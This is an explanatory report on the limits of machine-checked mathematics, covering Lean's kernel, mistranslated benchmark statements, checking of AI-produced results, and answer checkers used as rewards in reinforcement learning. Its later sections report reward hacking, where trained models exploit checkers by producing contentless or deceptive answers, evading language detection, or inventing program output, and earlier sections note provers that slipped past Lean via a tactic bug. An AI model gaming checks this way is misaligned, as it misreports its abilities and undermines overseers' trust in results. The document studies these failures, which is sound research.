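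### What Lean's kernel checks

A Lean proof is a complete record of how a statement follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. People usually generate the record with *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction" that Lean expands into detailed steps. Some tactics are large programs with bugs, and a language model that writes tactics also makes mistakes. These errors do little harm because the kernel checks the resulting proof and normally rejects it if a step is faulty.

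Lean is therefore close to a sound verifier, unlike language models that grade proofs in ordinary English, such as DeepSeekMath-V2. But Lean isn't complete, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show whether the statement is true.

The few known false acceptances bypassed the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20 that let a tactic called "apply?" leave a gap in a proof while Lean reported success, although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Another command, "native_decide", relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and known compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements. A prover can also get a result accepted without proving it by declaring it as an axiom.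 Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reviewer can catch such an axiom in seconds.

### Statements that change meaning in Lean

The statement "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" is false in Lean, though most readers would call it obvious. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number. Since −1 is not a natural number, Lean's designers made subtraction stop at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. For n = 3 the left side is 2 + 1 = 3, as expected, but for n = 0 it is 0 + 1 = 1.

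A mathematician can repair the statement by adding the condition that n is at least 1, or by stating it for integers, where 0 − 1 is −1. Lean will accept either version, but they are different theorems because only the second covers n = 0.

This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the faulty statement, and the failed attempts may prompt someone to check it. The same rule can also make a false claim true. In ordinary arithmetic, "n − 1 is at least 0 for every natural number n" fails at n = 0, but in Lean it holds for every n, so the kernel accepts a proof.

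Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in a collection called FormalMath, in a problem about two sets of numbers. M contains a² + 1 for a = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives 2, 5, 10, 17, … N contains b² − 4b + 5 for the same values of b, which gives 2, 1, 2, 5, 10, … Every number in M is also in N, and the problem asks for a proof of this. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, and N becomes 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, … The number 2 is now in M but not in N, so the claim is false.

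Lean can also hide the fact that something doesn't exist. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0, but Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. If a text went on to define r = 1/(n + 1) and claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, Lean would take n as 0 and r as 1 and accept the claim, even though the text never defined either number.

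### How often the formal statement is wrong

Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems already translated into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five of the most widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings and proved the defect in 398 of them, for instance by finding numbers that make the supposed theorem false.

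Dividing 4,833 by 10,000 would not give an error rate, because the versions overlap and the same defect can count several times. Most findings are also just warnings, such as a division where the checker couldn't confirm that the divisor isn't zero. On one benchmark, a language model dismissed 35% of the warnings without losing any confirmed defect. Of the 398 proven defects, 199 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. In the full version of FormalMath, the largest collection, the checkers proved 141 defects among 5,560 problems.

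Those 141 are a minimum, because the checkers can't detect a clean statement of the wrong problem. One Olympiad question in the benchmarks asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but one Lean version omits the equality cases. To find such omissions, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two language models 92 problems with known errors or corrections. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right. A reviewer who followed up every alarm would examine about four for each real error.

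Faulty statements distort the benchmark scores in both directions. The researchers ran two AI provers on 20 provably defective problems, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many of the faulty statements were easier than the originals, and correcting them lowered the scores.

The errors can be more frequent when a program does the translating. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a pipeline that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them. The pipeline's precision is 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepts are wrong. Most of these errors probably come from the translation, since the kernel is unlikely to have caused them.

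A much larger attempt went worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into some 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read parts of the result. One couldn't find a single accurate translation in a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. These comments concern particular books and don't give an error rate for the whole project, but they show that half a million lines can pass Lean's checks while the translations in a whole book are wrong.

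A mistranslation can also earn a system credit for solving an open problem. Volunteers have been translating the hundreds of unsolved questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean. Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of number 124 without human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that this version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the statement, but this warning sign only works when people already know that the problem is hard.

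### A correct theorem beside an unchecked proof

Even when the formal statement is faithful, a machine-checked proof does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this fact and asked it to turn the argument into Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of the theorem, although the proof the user submitted was still wrong.

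One would expect this from a program that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. If the original argument has an error, the program can only succeed by departing from that argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code and found differences. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest result in Lean needs m + 5. A later estimate differs in both its bound and its proof.

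Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But the code doesn't establish the paper's lemmas. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in other work has to check it by hand.

### Three results of 2026 and the people needed to check them

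AI systems produced several major mathematical results in 2026, and the amount of human checking they required varied enormously.

| Result | What a reader has to check | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample, July | One determinant and three substitutions | One person can do it by hand |
| Unit distance disproof, May | A long argument in number theory | Nine mathematicians rewrote and verified it |
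| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | 372 groups of results from many fields | Scattered specialists, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never flattens anything. The conjecture claimed that another polynomial map can then undo it, which would mean that no two points land in the same place.

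On July 19, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full. The map sends (x, y, z) to

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some patient algebra to confirm. The rest is arithmetic. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

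f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. It also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which builds on the result, notes that a reader can check the refutation entirely by hand and that a computer can repeat the check in exact arithmetic. It hardly matters that an AI found the map, because nobody has to trust the AI to accept the refutation. The two-dimensional case is still open.

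The unit distance problem has no such shortcut. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs, one for each side. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. An internal OpenAI model found that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. Drawing one set and counting its pairs can't confirm this, because the claim concerns infinitely many sets, which the proof builds from number systems of ever higher degree.

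*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and seven other mathematicians, presents a shorter, simpler and somewhat more general version of the proof, which they checked themselves. One of the nine, Will Sawin, separately published an explicit bound, and by June others were trying to improve on it (*Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, 2026). This adds some confidence, because people who build on a proof have a reason to notice its flaws. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides weaker support. It describes another AI system that reached the same central structure without internet access. The system's 22-page draft makes the approach look natural, but doesn't check OpenAI's proof.

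On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The unreleased model that produced them had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

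A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's late-November article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The November article still counts three withdrawals, and adds that some of the corrected manuscripts had errors that invalidated their conclusions.

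The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure is a poor guide to how many of the rest contain errors, because specialists read what interests them rather than a random sample. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven of them relevant, and told New Scientist that only one had a formal proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

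If 42% of the 372 groups have a Lean proof for their main result, about 216 don't. Assigning nine mathematicians to each of those, as many as worked on the unit distance proof, would take more than 1,900 assignments. Many of the results may be far easier to check, but some may be harder. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Readers could then have started with manuscripts where they need to check the statement but not every step of the proof.

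### Whether formal proofs will replace referees

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued in July 2026 that explaining and absorbing proofs is now the bottleneck in mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample supports his argument. Anyone could check it, but the formulas didn't show why they work. A geometric explanation, based on the tangent lines of a curve, followed four days later (Gao 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, heard of the counterexample within hours and didn't dispute it. In September he was still looking for a simple route to it, because he wanted to understand how someone could have found it without AI (van den Essen 2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

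A declaration started by 25 Fields medallists in September 2026, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, makes a related complaint. It describes solving problems as a means to understanding, and warns that mass-produced verdicts of "true" or "false" could harm the field. Length is also a problem, since nobody will learn much by reading the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from start to finish.

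The opposing view is that formalisation will remove most refereeing. Referees, the experts who review a paper before a journal publishes it, can spend months checking steps. With a Lean proof, they would only need to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are usually far shorter than the proof. For the Navier–Stokes result, referees who only wanted to know whether the theorem is true would not have to read a paper of more than 120 pages.

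The two views partly concern different jobs. Lean can take over checking the steps, which is probably the most tedious part of refereeing. The benchmark audit shows that reading the statement and definitions takes skill, since a wrong number type can reverse a claim. Someone still has to judge whether a result is new, credits earlier work, and contains ideas that are useful elsewhere. If AI systems produce hundreds of results at a time, referees may check fewer steps in each paper and still have more work overall.

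### Leaving four decisions to people

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a way to decide where people should look when there are too many results to read. Several tools check each claim, and a person makes decisions at four points:

1. Before the tools run, the person fixes the exact claims and what would count as success.
2. After they run, the person reviews how the tools interpreted any ambiguous wording.
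3. After an audit has compared the claims with what the tools actually checked, the person decides what to do about each mismatch.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of who contributed what.

The list of claims can't change once the tools start, so a program can't swap a hard claim for an easier one. An AI writes a separate version of each claim for each tool, working from the original wording, then translates each version back into plain language for comparison. The audit also changes one condition at a time and reruns the check. If a theorem supposedly needs n to be at least 1 and the proof still works without that condition, something is wrong with either the claim or its translation.

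Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two claims, using Lean and two commercial mathematics programs, Wolfram Language and MATLAB. All three tools confirmed the first claim, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second claim was that the maximum of xe^(−x), for x at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Only the claim's author knows which reading was intended, and the system tested both. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB couldn't settle either.

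A person first reviews claims with several readings, conflicting tools, inconclusive or refuted results, serious mismatches, or a back-translation that only partly fits. Claims that different kinds of tools have proved, with exact back-translations, get less attention. This sorting saved no work in the trial because both claims qualified for review. The second had two readings, and one step of MATLAB's proof of the first appeared only in a comment that MATLAB hadn't checked. Two claims chosen for their ambiguity are a poor test of how many a person could skip, and Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how much time the method saves or how many errors it finds.

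They also say its main weakness is that a claim will show no sign of a problem if every tool misreads it in the same way. Suppose an author writes that a function is "increasing" and means that it always rises. If the AI takes the word to allow flat stretches and doesn't notice the ambiguity, it will give all the tools the weaker claim. They will all prove it, and the claim will go to the back of the queue. This is a real risk in the current version because a single AI writes the input for every tool, as well as the back-translations and the audit. The three programs check the mathematics by different methods, but they all rely on that AI's reading of the sentence.

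Eigner and colleagues justify the human role partly by citing Bastounis and colleagues' proof that no program can always determine whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. That argument is weaker than it looks, since people can't solve every such case either. A better reason is that the author knows what they meant by "increasing". To catch shared misreadings, Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different AI model or a human reviewer. The sample would have to include claims on which all the tools agreed.

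## Answer checkers as the reward in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automated check of each answer supplies the reward for training a language model, so the model also learns from the checker's mistakes. The checker may issue millions of verdicts within days, and each one can change the model before anyone reviews the verdict.

### How a verdict changes the model

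Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a round of training into four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
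4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are correct. With a perfect checker, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the checker wrongly rejects one correct answer, the average drops to 0.375. The three accepted answers now get +1.29 and the five rejected ones get −0.77, so training discourages the rejected correct answer as strongly as the wrong ones.

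If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens when the model gets every answer wrong, when it gets every answer right, or when the checker accepts every answer.

A reward of 0 or 1 has no value for "unknown". If the checker can't read an answer, it normally gives 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

People can't review these verdicts one by one. In one experiment in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), each round used 1,024 questions with eight answers each, or 8,192 verdicts. At ten minutes a verdict, a reviewer would need 1,365 hours for a single round. After 450 rounds, the checker would have issued 3.7 million verdicts.

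### Correct answers that the rules reject

In mathematics, the checker usually compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Most checkers do this with handwritten rules, which can fail when the same answer is written in another form. Huang and colleagues show a rule-based checker rejecting 45° because the reference answer was π/4. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model answered 0.028672 and the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625.

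To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o labelled each response correct or incorrect. Two people then independently labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

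Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model. Each checker's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 99%. Its *recall*, the share of correct answers that it accepted, was lower. They report an average recall of 86%, which matches the simplest checker, one that mainly compares text. The other two averaged 92% and 93%.

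Recall fell on harder questions and for more capable models. On the hardest of the four datasets, the three checkers accepted 78% to 88% of correct answers. On a broader set of questions that included physics and finance, they accepted only 35% to 58%. This is unfortunate for training, because correct answers to hard questions are rare, and the model probably learns more from them than from additional correct answers to easy ones.

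A second checker can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small language model checks only the answers that the rules have rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, once with the rules alone and once with the hybrid. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules and 57.3 with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. The rules alone therefore produced most of the improvement, even though they wrongly rejected many correct answers.

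### A checker that improves on tests and fails in training

Huang and colleagues then trained the small language model on examples of correct verdicts. On answers that the rules hadn't accepted, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

Training looked normal for about 450 rounds. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers fell. The model had learned to exploit the checker, which accepted some answers with no mathematical content. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, when a model earns more reward without getting better at the task. The model's best benchmark average was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone, and its performance later collapsed. On another training dataset, the best average was 55.5 with this checker and 58.7 with the rules.

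Huang and colleagues next tested a range of checkers with 13 kinds of deceptive answers to 471 problems. The extra training had made their own checker easier to fool in some ways. One kind of deception fooled it 21.7% of the time before that training and 35.0% after. Larger checkers were generally harder to fool, but size alone didn't solve the problem.

The most robust checkers were models that output a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Two such checkers accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers across the six kinds of attack in the paper's main results. When the researchers used the larger one in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that checkers that write out their reasoning are more vulnerable because a deceptive answer can influence that reasoning.

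The small language model was also easy to fool before its extra training, with four of the six kinds of attack working more than 20% of the time. Yet the training run that used it showed no reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a checker can go unexploited through a full training run and still fail when used to train a more capable model.

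### How much of the signal survives

If a checker's errors are random, one number describes their effect on training. Let *t* be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A correct answer then earns *t* on average and a wrong answer earns *f*. The difference is

J = t − f,

which statisticians call Youden's index. Cai and colleagues write the expected reward as *f* for a wrong answer and *f* + J for a correct one. Both contain *f*, so it disappears when the training program subtracts the group average. What remains is J, which multiplies the signal that a perfect checker would have given.

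J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. For a rule-based checker with 86% recall, *t* is 0.86. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, while *f* is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, so a precision of 99% doesn't mean that *f* is 1%. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the checker accepts 430 of them and about 4 wrong ones, so *f* is about 0.01 and J is 0.85. If 800 are correct, it accepts 688 of them and about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, which lowers J to about 0.83.

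The same care matters more with a language model that Cai and colleagues tested as a checker. Among 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, or 16.2% and 33.6% of all the answers. J uses wrong rejections as a share of correct answers and wrong acceptances as a share of wrong answers, so subtracting these two percentages from 100% gives a misleading 0.50. If half of the answers were correct, the checker accepted 169 of 250 correct answers (67.6%) and 168 of 250 wrong ones (67.2%), so J is 0.004. No other split between correct and wrong answers would raise J above about 0.04, so the checker's verdicts gave almost no information about which of these answers were correct. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of the same 500 answers and wrongly accepted none.

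Rad and colleagues use J to predict where training ends up. Let *p* be the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to some question. In their simplified model of training,

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of each adjustment and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. So the sign of J decides the outcome:

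| J | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Positive | Wrong answers die out, and accuracy approaches 100% |
| Zero | Accuracy shows no systematic change |
| Negative | Wrong answers take over, and accuracy approaches zero |

The theory predicts that a checker with positive J, even one as low as 0.2, will eventually produce the same accuracy as a perfect checker, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding errors to the rewards while training a small model to write Python programs. Accuracy on new problems improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

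However, a real run may stop long before a model trained with a checker that sometimes rejects correct answers catches up with one trained with a perfect checker. In the theory, the share of wrong answers under a perfect checker eventually falls with the inverse square of training time, so ten times as much training leaves a hundredth of them. The same increase leaves a tenth if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers.

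J is also hard to measure in a way that predicts the results of training. Cai and colleagues trained four models with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Three improved, although less than with a rule-based checker, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse, with its average score falling from 12.6 to 8.7. A J near zero on one model's answers would have suggested no progress for any of the four models.

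### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Real checkers tend to accept the same kind of wrong answer repeatedly, and training makes accepted answers more common. The theory, however, assumes that a checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 5% are wrong but always accepted by the checker, and 75% are wrong and always rejected. The checker accepts only 5 of every 80 wrong answers, so J starts at 0.94. Training then eliminates the rejected answers. If correct answers and accepted mistakes stay in the same 4-to-1 ratio, the model ends with 80% correct answers and 20% wrong ones. The checker now accepts every answer, so J has fallen to 0, every advantage is zero, and training stops. The outcome is worse if the accepted mistake is easier to learn than the correct method.

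Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change during training, so this example doesn't contradict it, but it does show why J at the start is a poor forecast. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two small models to add three to six decimal numbers. The models began with about 20% of their answers correct and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. The researchers then built specific errors into the checker.

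| Error built into the checker | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer with a certain word | Accuracy stops improving or collapses, depending on the word |

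False rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other learned to confuse the language-detection software, and both then became more accurate. This is possible only when the checker accepts some alternative. If it rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject from it.

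False acceptances were more dangerous. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth step, which left the model little to learn from. Halving the range of acceptable errors, by allowing only answers that were too high or only those that were too low, made the results worse. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model learned to miss consistently in one direction.

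The effect of rewarding a word depended on the habits that came with it in the model's answers. Some words tended to appear in answers with sound working, and rewarding them only stopped the model from improving. Rewarding another word led a model to imitate a computer program and invent the program's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues could partly predict the result from how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. That prediction requires knowing which answers are correct and which phrase to look for.

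The researchers also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one every few steps. Doing this one step in ten was mostly enough to rescue runs that would otherwise have stopped improving. Runs heading for collapse still collapsed at that rate, but not when the researchers used the perfect checker every second step. A program can check sums automatically. If people had to do it, one step in ten would mean checking 12,800 answers over the 500-step run, or about 2,100 hours of work at ten minutes each. Every second step would take more than 10,000 hours.

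### When a cheap checker is good enough

These results seem to conflict with those of Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, with language models as checkers. Such questions have no single correct answer, so each checker judged answers against a list of criteria, and the training program combined the verdicts into a score. Three expensive models graded the trained models afterwards.

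Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, did nearly as well as the best checker in each comparison. On average, models trained with it scored one point lower on a 100-point scale and gained 95% of the available improvement. Grading with it cost about 99% less than with the expensive models. On a sample of the medical questions, it cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

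Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma partly because they had already seen its students' results, so a team choosing in advance would probably get a gap larger than one point. An even cheaper grader, chosen for its agreement with an expensive model, lost nearly three points on average and more than six in one comparison. They didn't train any model with the three expensive graders, so nobody knows how much better the results would have been.

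Training with some of the cheap checkers made models worse. The weakest checker left the smallest model well below its score before training. The result for Qwen3 8B, which graded answers from another copy of itself, is more puzzling. On the hard medical questions, it agreed with the expensive graders about as well as Gemma 4 26B did (both had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.76). Yet the model it trained ended up worse than before, while the model trained with Gemma was among the best. Average agreement with the expensive graders therefore didn't show which of the two checkers would be better for training.

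The final scores also came from language models, which may make the same mistakes as the checkers. Two human experts examined 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors. By the rule of three, that is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests this more directly, using the kind of errors a real checker already has. The checker was the tests for a set of programming tasks, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these tasks with the original tests as the reward, then repeated the training with about 100 extra tests per task instead. Zhang preregistered the analysis and defined a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points as acceptable.

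After 400 steps, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better on new tasks, with an upper 95% limit of 0.75 points, well within the margin. But the weaker tests inflated the model's reward by 8.37 points, which overstated its progress.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 answers that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.57% had verified bugs. Others failed because of quirks in the tests, so a larger test suite can also be wrong. For two other model families, the shares with bugs were 45% and 63%.

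These false acceptances were present from the first steps and didn't become more common. The untrained models made the same mistakes. In the largest group of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests why the weak tests did little harm. A program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task wouldn't help on the next, so the model had no general trick to learn. By contrast, the checkers that led to collapse could accept the same kind of bad answer on many questions.

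A checker that takes little compute is therefore a reasonable choice if its false acceptances are scattered and hard to produce on purpose, but a bad one if a model can get rewarded on every problem through one easy habit. Zhang's evidence covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs. False acceptances did not increase in a follow-up run twice as long, but a larger model might learn to exploit a weakness that these small ones did not.

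Zhang also found an easy way to identify problem tasks before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and a script counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with high counts tended to reward wrong programs later, during training (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical). A team with a few days for manual review could use these counts to decide which tests to repair first.

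### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin argued in September 2026 that it is impossible to find the false acceptances in a training run from its record of questions, answers, verdicts and rewards alone.

Suppose a checker accepts answers A and B and rejects answer C. A is correct, but B could be either correct or wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the rewards are the same, the model changes in the same way, and it produces the same later answers. Because the two cases leave identical records, no analysis of those records can tell them apart, however much data the run produces.

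The argument assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness in the record, and that nobody knows the checker's error rate beforehand. It applies equally to rejected answers, unless a rejection comes with proof, such as an input on which a program fails.

In the failed run by Huang and colleagues, the training reward rose while the model got worse, so the run looked like a success judging by the reward alone. The researchers noticed the problem because, at regular intervals, they had GPT-4o judge the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. This gave them evidence besides the reward, although GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

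A human audit does the same. Suppose a checker accepts 70% of a model's answers, and reviewers find 30 errors in a random sample of 300 accepted answers. Then about 10% of accepted answers are wrong, and about 63% of all answers are both accepted and correct. Given the sample size, the uncertainty range for that 63% is roughly 60% to 65%. The estimate soon goes out of date because the model keeps changing.

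Correcting the reported accuracy is easier than correcting the training. Lowering the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to 0.9 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the training program divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also shrinks by a tenth. Cai and colleagues warn that this division can cancel a correction entirely.

To change what the model learns, reviewers have to distinguish between kinds of accepted answers in the audit. Suppose they find that 98% of accepted answers with full working are correct, but only 20% of those without working. The program could then reward the two kinds with 0.98 and 0.20. In a group with one accepted answer of each kind and two rejected ones, the average reward is 0.295. The reward for the answer without working is now below average, so training discourages it. The reviewers have to think of that distinction themselves and audit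 enough answers of each kind to estimate both rates.

### Training without a definite verdict

If a checker's rejections are doubtful, the training program can send them to a second checker. The hybrid that raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 sent every rejection. Cai and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation, sending a random tenth of the rejections to a small language model.

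The sample also gives an estimate of how many correct answers the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 600 answers and reject 400. The program sends 40 of the rejected answers to the second checker, which overturns 10 of the rejections. Scaling up by ten gives about 100 false rejections. If the accepted answers are all correct, there are about 700 correct answers, and the rules reject about 14% of them.

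Cai and colleagues used this estimate to change the training weights. With a false-rejection rate of 14%, each accepted answer gets a weight of +0.14 and each rejected answer gets −0.86. A correct answer is accepted 86% of the time and rejected 14% of the time, so its average weight is zero (0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86). The rules almost always reject wrong answers, so training makes those answers less likely. Because the model's probabilities must add up to 100%, correct answers become more likely.

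The table gives the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per question.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Rules with appeals | Appeals and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

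Three of the four models did worse with appeals alone than with the rules. One possible reason is that the second checker accepted wrong answers. Another is that sampling only a tenth of the rejections leaves rewards partly to chance, so one correct answer can get a reward when an identical one doesn't. Adding the new weights improved all four models. But when each model had eight attempts per question, two of them did slightly better with the rules alone.

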